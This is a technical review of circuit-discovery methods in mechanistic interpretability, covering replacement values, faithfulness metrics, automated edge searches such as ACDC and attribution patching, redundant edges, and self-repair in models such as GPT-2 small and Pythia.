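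Patching with a contrast prompt can also miss part of a circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a coding task in which both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, though the name varies across pairs. Patching between the paired prompts completely misses the part of the circuit that copies the variable name to the final token.

Zero ablation avoids this problem, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, so zeros may affect later components in ways unrelated to the missing information. Contrast values aren't neutral either. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced everything in the model with averages, its accuracy was about one third, the same as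 guessing. When they used contrast values instead, it was never right, because the contrast prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, which added evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing the evidence for the right one.

Small circuits may be especially sensitive to the choice of replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selects edge circuits using contrast values and then retests some of them with averages. On the Python documentation task, circuits in two models fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while one in a third model still reached 0.92. The circuits that withstood a change of replacement value generally kept most of the model's edges. This fits the idea that the replacement value matters more when researchers replace more edges.

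Researchers can also report how the result depends on the replacement instead of choosing one replacement value. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effects of removing fixed sets of heads and of patching them in both directions, without assuming that one circuit is right for every kind of replacement. Researchers could do the same for a set of edges.

### Errors that cancel across prompts

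Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% from two averages, the circuit's mean logit difference and the model's. Large errors on individual prompts can cancel out in such averages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit gives 3.5 and 1. Both average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100%, although it is wrong by 0.5 on each prompt. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 87.5% and 200%, which average about 144%.

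Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid the cancellation by measuring the size of the error on each prompt before averaging. In the notation of the two-layer network, G(x) is the model's output on the clean input x, and G_H(x, x′) is the output when the paths in hypothesis H receive x and all other paths receive the contrast input x′. The average unexplained effect is

AUE(H) = E[ δ(G(x), G_H(x, x′)) ]

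where E is the average over pairs of prompts, and δ is a measure of dissimilarity that is never negative, such as the absolute difference. The researcher then divides by the average total effect (ATE), which is the same quantity when every path receives the contrast input:

proportion explained = 1 − AUE(H) / ATE

In the example, if the logit difference on both contrast prompts is 0, the total effect is 2.25 and the unexplained effect is 0.5, so the circuit explains 78% of the total effect.

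A researcher may want some errors to cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a study of prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. The model may favour the more common word whatever the question, and adding matching prompts that ask which is smaller would cancel this bias in the average. But averaging can also hide real failures of the circuit, a weakness they note in Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure.

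Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the most extreme scores are mostly harmless. Scores still varied widely when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, so fitting one circuit to many prompts can't be the main cause. The worst scores came from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, so even a small gap between circuit and model was a huge percentage of that effect. The actual gap tended to be smaller on those prompts. This explains the outliers well, but it is less clear that it also explains a spread of 50 points among ordinary prompts.

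In the same study, Wu and colleagues found that prompts with different templates activate different circuits, which is another reason to distrust a single average. In a verb agreement task, GPT-2 small's circuits for different templates fell into two groups that shared almost no edges. They found that templates also mattered in the indirect object task, so one score for all 15 templates may average over several different circuits.

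Recent papers still average differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides one average by another, so errors can cancel. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares the circuit's answer with the model's answer on each prompt, including prompts the model gets wrong, so a circuit scores lower when it corrects the model's mistakes.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how far apart two faithfulness scores for the same circuit can be when only the test prompts change. With 200 prompts, the median gap was 5.6 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two diagrams may be due only to the choice of prompts.

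### Repairing the textbook account of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied their stricter measure to a standard claim about organization, the account of how induction heads work. For a prompt such as "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", where the next token should be "athan", the simplest version of the account gives the induction head three connections:

- Its query, at the second "N", comes straight from the token vector there.
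- Its key, at the first "athan", comes from a previous-token head.
- Its value, also at "athan", comes straight from the token vector there.

They tested this in a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. They used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They then measured the change in the model's loss on each next token across 100,000 passages of web text. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually follows. Giving contrast inputs to every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 on average, which was the total effect to be explained. Paths that did not pass through either head kept their clean inputs throughout.

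| Account | Connections added | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | The three connections above | 28.2% |
| First refinement | Routes through all eight first-layer heads, from the relevant token | 48.6% |
| Second refinement | Routes from a window of three recent tokens to the query and key | 55.2% |
| Third refinement | Routes from the attended token itself to the key of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

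When the researchers restricted only one input at a time, the textbook account explained 64.1% of the effect for the value, 48.7% for the query and 53.3% for the key. When they restricted all three at once, it explained little more than a quarter of the effect.

The first refinement came from looking at where the first-layer heads attend. Several attend strongly to their own position, so they write a transformed copy of the token already there. The induction heads could have learned to read these copies in addition to the original token. Adding the routes that carry these copies raised the score for the value to 86.2% and for the query to 72.6%. For the key, the researchers added the corresponding routes from the token just before "athan" and removed those from earlier tokens, but the score hardly changed.

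That small change suggested that the earlier tokens mattered after all. Some first-layer heads, especially 0.6, attend to several recent tokens. The induction heads might therefore match a short phrase instead of a single token, which would help when the same word has appeared in different contexts. The second refinement restored the routes from the recent tokens to the key and added similar routes to the query. Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well.

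For the third, the researchers looked at which words the account failed to explain. On each token of a newspaper article, they compared the loss of the original model with that of a model in which head 1.5 received clean signals only along the claimed paths. The restricted model did worse on words such as "Newport" when they had already appeared, even where induction would not predict them. This suggested that head 1.5 also raises the probability of tokens simply because they have occurred before, a cruder behavior the researchers call parroting. Parroting requires the head's key to contain information about the token it attends to, but in the textbook account the key contains only information about the token before.

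They checked this idea on two subsets of the text. The account with the second refinement explained about 76% of the effect where induction helps, but only about 46% where copying any earlier token helps, as one would expect if the account left out parroting. Adding the new routes raised the score on the full dataset by 18.3 points.

This is the clearest example of an organizational hypothesis that failed a test and could be repaired. A node-level test might have shown that the account needed more first-layer heads, but it could not have led to the second and third refinements, which add only connections among heads already in the account. Together, these two refinements raise the score by almost 25 points. The textbook account had the right induction heads and a real connection to each of their inputs, but it omitted other connections the heads used.

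Adding paths brings the account closer to the full model, and including every path gives a score of 100% by definition, so a rising score is weak evidence by itself. The refinements are more convincing because each was based on attention patterns or specific errors, and the total number of added paths was modest. About a quarter of the effect remains unexplained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the two heads may have further functions.

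### Cut-offs and rival sets of edges

No rule settles how much of an effect a circuit has to explain, and the threshold chosen can change the resulting diagram. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares indirect object circuits in a standard model and in one trained to resist adversarial inputs, both with the same graph of possible connections as GPT-2 small. At 70% faithfulness, the standard model has the smaller circuit. At 90%, its circuit needs 4,000 edges and the robust model's needs only 1,000. At 95%, they need 16,000 and 2,000. A better method of ranking the edges might find smaller circuits, but 16,000 is about half of all the edges in the standard model, far too many for a readable diagram.

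A high score doesn't show that a set of edges is the only one that works. Makou and colleagues repeated their search three times on fresh samples of the same kind of text. In the largest Pythia model, only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet across the five models, a circuit did about as well on another sample's test data as on its own, with average ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Readers who saw only one of these circuits couldn't tell which of its edges another search would have replaced.

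Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. Edges that recurred in at least three of their five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were among the most stable, with 85 to 100% of them appearing in all five conditions.

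## Searching for edges automatically

Wang and colleagues chose the edges of the indirect object circuit by eye. A search program instead applies one fixed rule to every edge in the graph and returns those that pass. This saves a lot of work and leaves less to the researcher's judgement, although the researcher still chooses the prompts, the measure and the cut-off.

### Removing one edge at a time

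Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the best-known program of this kind, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). The researcher supplies a graph, pairs of clean and contrast prompts, and a threshold τ. The program starts from the complete graph and works backwards:

1. Begin at the logits and take the edges that enter that node, one at a time.
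2. Give the edge its contrast value, while every edge removed earlier also keeps its contrast value.
3. Measure how far the output now is from the full model's output.
4. If the distance has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move to the next node back and repeat until no nodes remain.

The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities:

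D(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

Here P(t) is the probability the full model gives token t, and Q(t) is the probability the pruned graph gives it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree on every token and positive otherwise.

The table below shows the rule applied to the two-layer network with an output of 12. The contrast input is 0, the distance is the absolute difference from 12, and τ is 2.5.

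| Edge tested | Output without it | Rise in distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 → output | 3 | 9 | Keep |
| f0 → output | 10 | 2 | Remove |
| x → output | 9 | 1 | Remove |
| f0 → f1 | 3 | 6 | Keep |
| x → f1 | 6 | 3 | Keep |
| x → f0 | 3 | 6 | Keep |

The program keeps four of the six edges, and the pruned network outputs 9. Its error of 3 exceeds τ because the threshold limits how much error each removal may add, not the total error.

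Path patching tests a connection in a model that is otherwise intact. ACDC tests it in a model that the program has already partly dismantled, so whether an edge survives can depend on which edges came before it. Conmy and colleagues normally tested higher-numbered heads in a layer first. On an induction task in a small two-layer transformer, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by starting with the lower-numbered heads. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so a difference that depends on them can't be a fact about the mechanism. (Edges that can stand in for one another are a likely cause, since the first one tested looks unnecessary.)

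### Comparison with circuits found by hand

The result that drew most attention in 2023 came from the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and favours two-digit endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. However, Conmy and colleagues' reference version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC left out about three quarters of them.

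On the indirect object task, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. Conmy and colleagues say the nine belong to three classes, but they contradict themselves on whether Previous Token Heads are one of them. The run used 50 prompts from a single sentence template and did not separate the heads' query, key and value inputs, so it could not show which of these inputs carried one head's effect on another. The run also missed the Negative Name Movers. ACDC found them with a much lower threshold, but the graph then had 443 edges and included several heads, such as 9.2 and 11.11, that are not in the manual circuit.

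Conmy and colleagues also varied the threshold and recorded the share of the reference edges that the program found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. They summarized the trade-off between these rates as the area under a curve, which is 1 for a perfect result and about 0.5 for guessing.

| Task | KL divergence, contrast prompts | KL divergence, zero ablation | Task's own measure, contrast prompts |
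|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.589 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.461 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.972 |

ACDC is the same in every cell, and only the replacement value or the measure changes. On two of the three tasks, either change removes much of ACDC's advantage over guessing. The 68-edge result used the task's own measure, with which ACDC did worst overall on Greater-Than, so it is a poor guide to how ACDC usually performs. The pattern reversed on two small compiled transformers, where ACDC recovered the reference circuit perfectly only with zero ablation. Miller and colleagues later disputed what the right reference circuit was.

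The manual circuits are an uncertain standard. For the indirect object task, the reference circuit has 1,041 edges because Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in another wherever the published diagram has an arrow between the two classes. Wang and colleagues never tested these edges one by one, so some may do nothing, and a program that correctly left those out would get a lower score.

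### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests, which becomes expensive in large models. Edge attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces the separate experiments with an estimate:

effect of u → v ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

The sender's output is zᵤ on the clean input and z′ᵤ on the contrast input. The gradient ∇ᵥM gives the rate at which the measure M changes with each number in the receiver's input. In the two-layer network, replacing f0's output for f1 changes f1's input by −2, and the network's output changes three times as fast as that input, so the estimate is −2 × 3 = −6. This exactly matches the effect of patching the edge. For any number of edges, the method needs one forward run on each input and one backward run on the clean input.

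The estimate is exact here because f1 is linear. Suppose instead that the receiver outputs the smaller of its input and 1, and that this output is the measure. If the sender gives 2 on the clean input and 0 on the contrast input, patching the edge lowers the measure from 1 to 0. But when the receiver's input is 2, changing it slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0, the estimated effect is −2 × 0 = 0, and the method would discard the edge even though the whole result depends on it.

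Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repaired this with integrated gradients, a technique that other researchers had developed for measuring the importance of input words. Instead of taking the gradient at the clean input alone, they average it over m steps between the contrast input x′ and the clean input x:

effect of u → v ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

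In the example, five steps bring the sender's output to 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is −0.8. With more steps, the estimate approaches the true value of −1. The intermediate inputs are blends of token vectors that don't correspond to any actual text, which is another way the method departs from states the model normally enters.

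The change also lets researchers use KL divergence as the measure. On the clean input, the model's divergence from itself is zero. This is its minimum, so the gradient is also zero, and the original method would score every edge zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared the two versions on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built each circuit backwards from the logits, repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on the contrast inputs. The integrated-gradients version did as well as the original or better on every task. It led by about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than and by at least 0.2 on a task that involves naming the country a capital belongs to. On subject–verb agreement, the original version's circuits stayed completely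 unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because it left out the connection from the token vectors to the first MLP layer. On the indirect object task, both versions levelled off at about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits built from real patching effects soon passed 0.8.

The integrated-gradients version found better circuits because it agreed more closely with patching about the 50 or so most important edges, which largely determine whether a small circuit works. Both versions made large errors in predicting the effect of patching an edge, and the integrated-gradients version was only slightly more accurate on average. Its ranking of all the edges was further from patching's than the other version's was. A high score is therefore a reasonable sign that an edge is worth testing, but not a measurement of the edge's effect.

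### Learning which edges to keep

Both methods assess edges one at a time. Another approach adjusts all of them together, using a mask. Each edge gets a number mᵤᵥ between 0 and 1, and the receiver's input becomes a blend of clean and contrast signals:

input to v = Σᵤ [mᵤᵥ zᵤ + (1 − mᵤᵥ) z′ᵤ]

Training adjusts each edge's mask value to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty with weight λ pushes the values towards 0. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the researcher rounds each value to 0 or 1. Subnetwork probing, an earlier method, learned masks over components, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* applied the idea to edges.

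Because the training can combine edges freely, it may find a combination that imitates the behaviour without being responsible for it. Conmy and colleagues tested for this with "reset networks". They shuffled some of the model's weights, which destroys its ability to do the task but preserves the typical size of its activations. They then used each method to search the shuffled model for a circuit that matched the original model's output. No such circuit should exist, but subnetwork probing still improved the match, clearly with zero ablation and somewhat with contrast values. All the methods did much better on the trained model, so the result is a reason to be cautious about masks but doesn't refute them.

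In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to do the search. The program starts from the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that the integrated-gradients method scores highest. At each step it can stop, remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or remove all of one component's remaining outgoing edges. It is rewarded for removing edges and heavily penalized if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka trained it on twelve behaviours, four versions each of the indirect object, Greater-Than and documentation tasks, and then tested it on seven new ones. Without more training, it found circuits with a faithfulness of 0.997 for gendered pronouns and 0.826 for a simple syllogism. Brief extra training cut the syllogism circuit from 1,175 edges to 290 and raised its faithfulness to 0.92.

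Khadka also ran the older methods on the same graph, which gives a rare direct comparison. The table shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, where 1 means no divergence from the full model and 0 means as much divergence as cutting every edge causes.

| Behaviour | ACDC | Integrated gradients, scored by logit difference | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
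| Indirect object | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (reached 0.89) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| A country's capital | Not reached (best 0.72) | Not reached with 3,000 | 650 (reached 0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of the ten behaviours Khadka compared, but needed about 3,400 to 20,000 model runs for each one. MechRL needed about 2,500 runs per behaviour, after training that took about 600,000 runs. Khadka acknowledges that other methods use less compute or are better at finding small circuits, and presents MechRL as evidence that a search procedure can transfer between behaviours.

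Between 30 and 50% of the edges in MechRL's circuits ranked too low to appear in a circuit of the same size built from the highest scores alone. Deleting these edges reduced faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours, so choosing edges only by score would have left out connections that the rest of the circuit needed.

### Searches in larger models

Most of this work has used GPT-2 small, which is small enough to search fully and has circuits already found by hand for comparison. Methods that work on it may not work on other models, as Brunello and colleagues found when they tried their path-by-path search on Qwen-2.5.

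Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, applied the integrated-gradients method to GPT-2 small and three newer open models with three to four billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3). They studied how a model chooses between people and things when it continues a passive sentence. "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" should continue with something inanimate. They measured this choice as the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things. For each model, they found the circuit using 500 prompt pairs and evaluated it on other pairs, all chosen from the 45 to 50% of pairs that the model handled correctly.

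A circuit with 1.74% of the edges reached 85% faithfulness in Qwen 3, while the other models required 7 to 13%. Random sets of the same number of edges scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges from the full model lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, while removing other groups of 20 did comparatively little damage. When Punzo and colleagues repeated the search on three samples of prompts, the overlap between the resulting circuits was between 0.8 and 1 (the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit).

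These are good results for a search, but the circuit may have little to do with animacy itself. One of the highest-ranked edges runs from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, and Hanna and colleagues found the same edge essential for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The clean and contrast prompts differ in their verb, and that difference enters the model through the token vectors. An early connection needed to process any word will therefore score highly, whatever the later computation does with the difference.

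Changing the task gives some indication of how specific the circuits are. When Punzo and colleagues kept the sentences but replaced the common nouns with names of people and things, the original circuits had a faithfulness between 0.53 and 0.91. New searches on this version produced circuits that overlapped with the old ones by about 0.4 to 0.7. When both the sentences and the nouns changed, the original circuits were correct 5 to 52% of the time, while the full models were correct 84 to 94% of the time. They conclude that the circuits capture only part of the computation and are not unique.

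### What a place in the graph means

How an edge entered the published graph affects what a reader can infer from it. Some methods assess only nodes. Two early examples are subnetwork probing in its original form and a method that ranks heads by an importance score. Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two nodes chosen by these methods as part of the circuit. In the parallel two-part system, where A and B each copy the input and the output needs both, such a method would choose A and B. If the graph allows a connection from A to B, the circuit would then include it because both nodes matter, even though B ignores A.

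This inclusive approach can also fail to reproduce the behaviour, as it did for the Python documentation circuit. Keeping all 464 connections among the circuit's eight heads and the model's input and output gave a divergence of 0.83 from the full model. An ACDC circuit with 258 edges came closer, with a divergence of 0.33.

When a method does select individual edges, researchers have often judged it by its overlap with a circuit found by hand. The same task shows that two circuits can overlap closely and both fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. The manual diagram has 37 edges, and with a stricter threshold ACDC returned a very similar graph with 34. The full model favours the right variable name by 0.48 in logit difference. When contrast values replace everything outside the circuit, the manual circuit favours a wrong name by 1.6 and the ACDC circuit by 1.7.

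Hanna and colleagues found an even larger gap on the indirect object task. The smallest circuit from the original attribution method that contained at least 90% of the manually found nodes had a faithfulness of 0%, compared with 51% for Greater-Than. One likely reason for the 0% is that the manual list has no MLP layers, so a circuit can match it almost perfectly and still lack essential connections through them.

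Overlap is also an unreliable way to compare tasks. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit achieved only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't be used to predict this difference. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap correlated strongly with cross-task faithfulness, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges, but mostly because pairs with very little overlap also had very low cross-task faithfulness.

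Hanna and colleagues tested whether each overlap was larger than chance would produce. If two circuits have n and K nodes out of N, the probability that random selection would give them exactly k in common is

C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two random sets of 60 nodes from the 158 in GPT-2 small would share about 23, while two random sets of 400 edges from its 32,491 would share about 5. A moderate overlap in edges is therefore much harder to get by chance than the same overlap in nodes. But a significant result only rules out that the circuits are unrelated random draws. Two quite different mechanisms that both use the first MLP layer could pass easily.

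### Many circuits with the same score

More than one circuit can usually achieve a high faithfulness score, which limits the score's value as evidence of how a mechanism is organized. This is true even when every edge makes its own separate contribution. Suppose that 100 edges each supply 1% of the logit difference and that the target is 85%. Any 85 of them reach the target, so about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ circuits of the minimum size have the same score. A search program returns one of these, although each of the 15 edges it leaves out contributes as much as each edge it keeps.

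In practice, edges contribute unequally, so the strongest will appear in nearly every successful circuit and the choice among the weak ones will be more or less arbitrary. This would explain why Makou and colleagues found different but about equally good circuits when they repeated their search. It also suggests that the high stability in the animacy study depends partly on using the same search method and similar prompts each time. In Khadka's comparison, ACDC and MechRL both passed 0.9 on the indirect object task, one with 211 edges and the other with 1,123.

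Raising the target to 100% removes this particular freedom, but then the circuit may include most of the model. Hanna and colleagues suggest that a circuit should be nearly unique if it is also complete, meaning that it responds to further damage in the same way as the full model. They did not test for completeness, because that would require many more experiments and nobody has settled which further damage to inflict. They recommend publishing every edge's score along with the circuit. In the example with 100 equal edges, a reader could then see that the boundary was arbitrary.

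Controls with random edges don't solve the problem, because they only show that a circuit is better than an arbitrary set. That is a low standard, since a random set will usually break most of the routes from the prompt to the logits. The difference between two good circuits matters more for understanding how the mechanism is organized. If one includes an edge from A to B and the other doesn't, the scores alone can't show which is right, and someone has to patch that edge.

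### Proposing an arrangement and testing one

The textbook account of induction could fail Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test because it specified its connections in advance. An automatic search can't fail this way because it always returns a graph. If the first graph scores badly, the researcher can lower the threshold until the score is acceptable. A reported faithfulness of 85% then mostly reflects the score at which the researcher chose to stop.

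Evaluating the circuit on fresh prompts partly solves this problem. If a circuit found on 500 prompt pairs also works on other pairs, as in the animacy study, it reflects something the prompts have in common. But fresh prompts don't correct for the number of edges the program examined. If chance pushed one useless edge in a thousand over the threshold, about 32 of the edges in GPT-2 small would be included, nearly half the number in ACDC's whole Greater-Than circuit. A faithfulness test wouldn't reveal them, because including a useless edge doesn't make a circuit less faithful.

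Conmy and colleagues describe their program as a way to generate hypotheses. It covers only hypotheses about which paths matter, and they recommend a more detailed method, causal scrubbing, for testing claims about what information a component carries. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), likewise treats rankings from attribution methods as proposals that researchers should check with real interventions on the edges they keep. Checking can take more computing time than scoring the edges, as it did when Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness in larger models.

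An early study of pronouns combined the two stages. Chris Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to investigate how GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They divided the graph by token position, and the search suggested an unexpected route in which information about the name goes first to the position of "is", where later heads pick it up. They then looked at unpatched runs of the model and found that heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend from "is" back to the name and that head 10.9 attends to "is". They also used path patching on the nodes in between. Either test could have contradicted their specific claim about which components pass the signal on and where in the sentence they do so.

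## Connections that substitute for or depend on one another

Path patching usually changes one connection, or a small group, in an otherwise intact model. But how much a connection matters can depend on which others are working, because some effects need several connections together and others need only one of several. Testing edges one at a time can miss these relationships.

### Two edges into one node

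Suppose edges a and b enter the same node. On the clean input, a carries 1 and b carries 2, while both carry 0 on the contrast input. The table shows the effect of replacing the clean signals under three rules for combining them.

| Rule | Clean output | Cost of replacing a | Cost of replacing b | Cost of replacing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: min(a + b, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND: max(a + b − 2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
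| Sum: a + b | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a node outputs 1 when either of two active edges, a or b, is intact (an OR rule). A researcher who patches a, restores it and then patches b will see no change either time and conclude that neither edge matters, although the node's whole output comes from them. If the node instead needs both edges (an AND rule), patching either one alone lowers the output by 1. The two effects add up to 2, although the total output was only 1, and they are the same effects the researcher would see if the node added two separate contributions of 1.

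Patching both edges at once distinguishes the rules. The interaction is the drop in output from replacing both signals minus the sum of the drops from replacing each one alone. It is 1 for the OR node, −1 for the AND node and 0 for the sum. Starting from the contrast input and restoring one clean signal also distinguishes OR from AND, because the OR node returns to 1 while the AND node stays at 0.

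An attention head has something like an AND relation built in, because its attention depends on the product of a query and a key, and spoiling either can break a match. The induction experiments of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fit this. The unexplained shares from restricting the value, query and key inputs one at a time add up to 134% of the effect, yet restricting all three together left only 72% unexplained. (Average absolute errors can overlap for other reasons, so this is weak evidence of an AND relation.)

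### Searches that return half of a redundant pair

ACDC, the search program that removes an edge if the output barely moves, gives a result on the OR node that depends only on the order in which it tests the edges. With a threshold of 0.5, if it tests a first, the output doesn't change, so it removes a. When it then tests b, the output falls from 1 to 0, so it keeps b. If it starts with b, it removes b and keeps a. Either circuit reproduces the clean output exactly.

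Edge attribution patching misses both edges because the OR rule's gradient is zero at the clean input. The integrated-gradients version finds them by averaging the gradient along the path from the contrast input to the clean input. If both signals grow in proportion, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so a scores −1/3 and b scores −2/3. The AND node gives the same two scores because its gradient is 1 only for the last third, so the averaged method finds the edges under either rule but doesn't show how they combine.

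In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested three search methods on a toy transformer with one layer and two heads, built in AND, OR and sum versions. In the OR version, ACDC kept only one of the two edges, and the search order determined which. A method that learns an edge mask also kept only one, determined by the mask's starting values. Edge attribution patching kept neither. All three methods found both edges in the AND and sum versions. When the searches started from the contrast input instead, the results for AND and OR swapped.

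### The Backup Name Movers

Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They ablated all three Name Mover heads at once to check whether they had missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching in the damaged model and found that other heads had taken over. They chose eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and called them Backup Name Movers. Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like Name Movers. Two, 10.2 and 11.9, attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 mostly attends to the first mention of the subject and copies it, and 9.7 attends to the second mention and lowers the subject's score. The Negative Name Movers lowered the right answer's score less than before, and 10.7 even began to raise it.

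The Name Movers appear to hardly matter as a group if the only test is removing them. Path patching had shown large effects because it holds every other head at its clean output, so no other head could respond to the change.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give a small equation for this kind of arrangement. A component x copies an input u, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

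where f is 0 when x = u, and equals u otherwise. With u = 1, x supplies the whole output and f is idle. Setting x to 0 makes f supply 1 instead, so y doesn't change and x appears to do nothing. Edge interventions reveal more. Replacing x with 0 only where the output reads it lowers y to 0. Replacing it only where f reads it raises y to 2, because f adds its 1 although nothing is missing. The node ablation combines a loss of 1 with a gain of 1, and separating the two edges shows both.

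### Self-repair in other models

In self-repair, later parts of a model make up for the loss of an earlier part. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated each layer in turn by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They then compared the resulting change in the top answer's logit with the layer's direct effect, which is the amount the layer's own output adds to that logit.

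For most layers, the ablation did less damage than the direct effect would suggest, for two reasons. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual, as layer 20 did when layer 18 was ablated. Some late MLP layers also normally lower the score of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation of an attention layer that had been raising it. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

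Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from one task to general text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training data and found partial repair of many heads, especially in later layers. They found similar results in several other models. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

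Part of this repair involves no other component at all, only the final normalization, which magnifies the rest of the residual stream when an ablation shortens it. If S and S′ are the lengths by which the model divides before and after the ablation, and DE is the head's direct effect, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in DE

If the logit is 10, the ablation completely removes a head's direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change of scale has therefore repaired 0.19 of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to this rescaling. They measured the ratio for one head of the smaller Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens when the replacement came from other text, and on all of them with zero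 ablation.

A repaired loss alone does not show that two components are substitutes. The researcher also has to find which later component changed its output and check that the change remains with the normalization scale fixed at its value from the clean run.

### Standby capacity or a product of the intervention

Ablation doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't have created a new connection. The Backup Name Movers would already have responded this way to that state of the residual stream. But the ablation may have put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces, in which case the response would have no role in normal use.

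Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards networks that can work without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it could still have contributed in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components by accident and favour networks that keep working when this happens.

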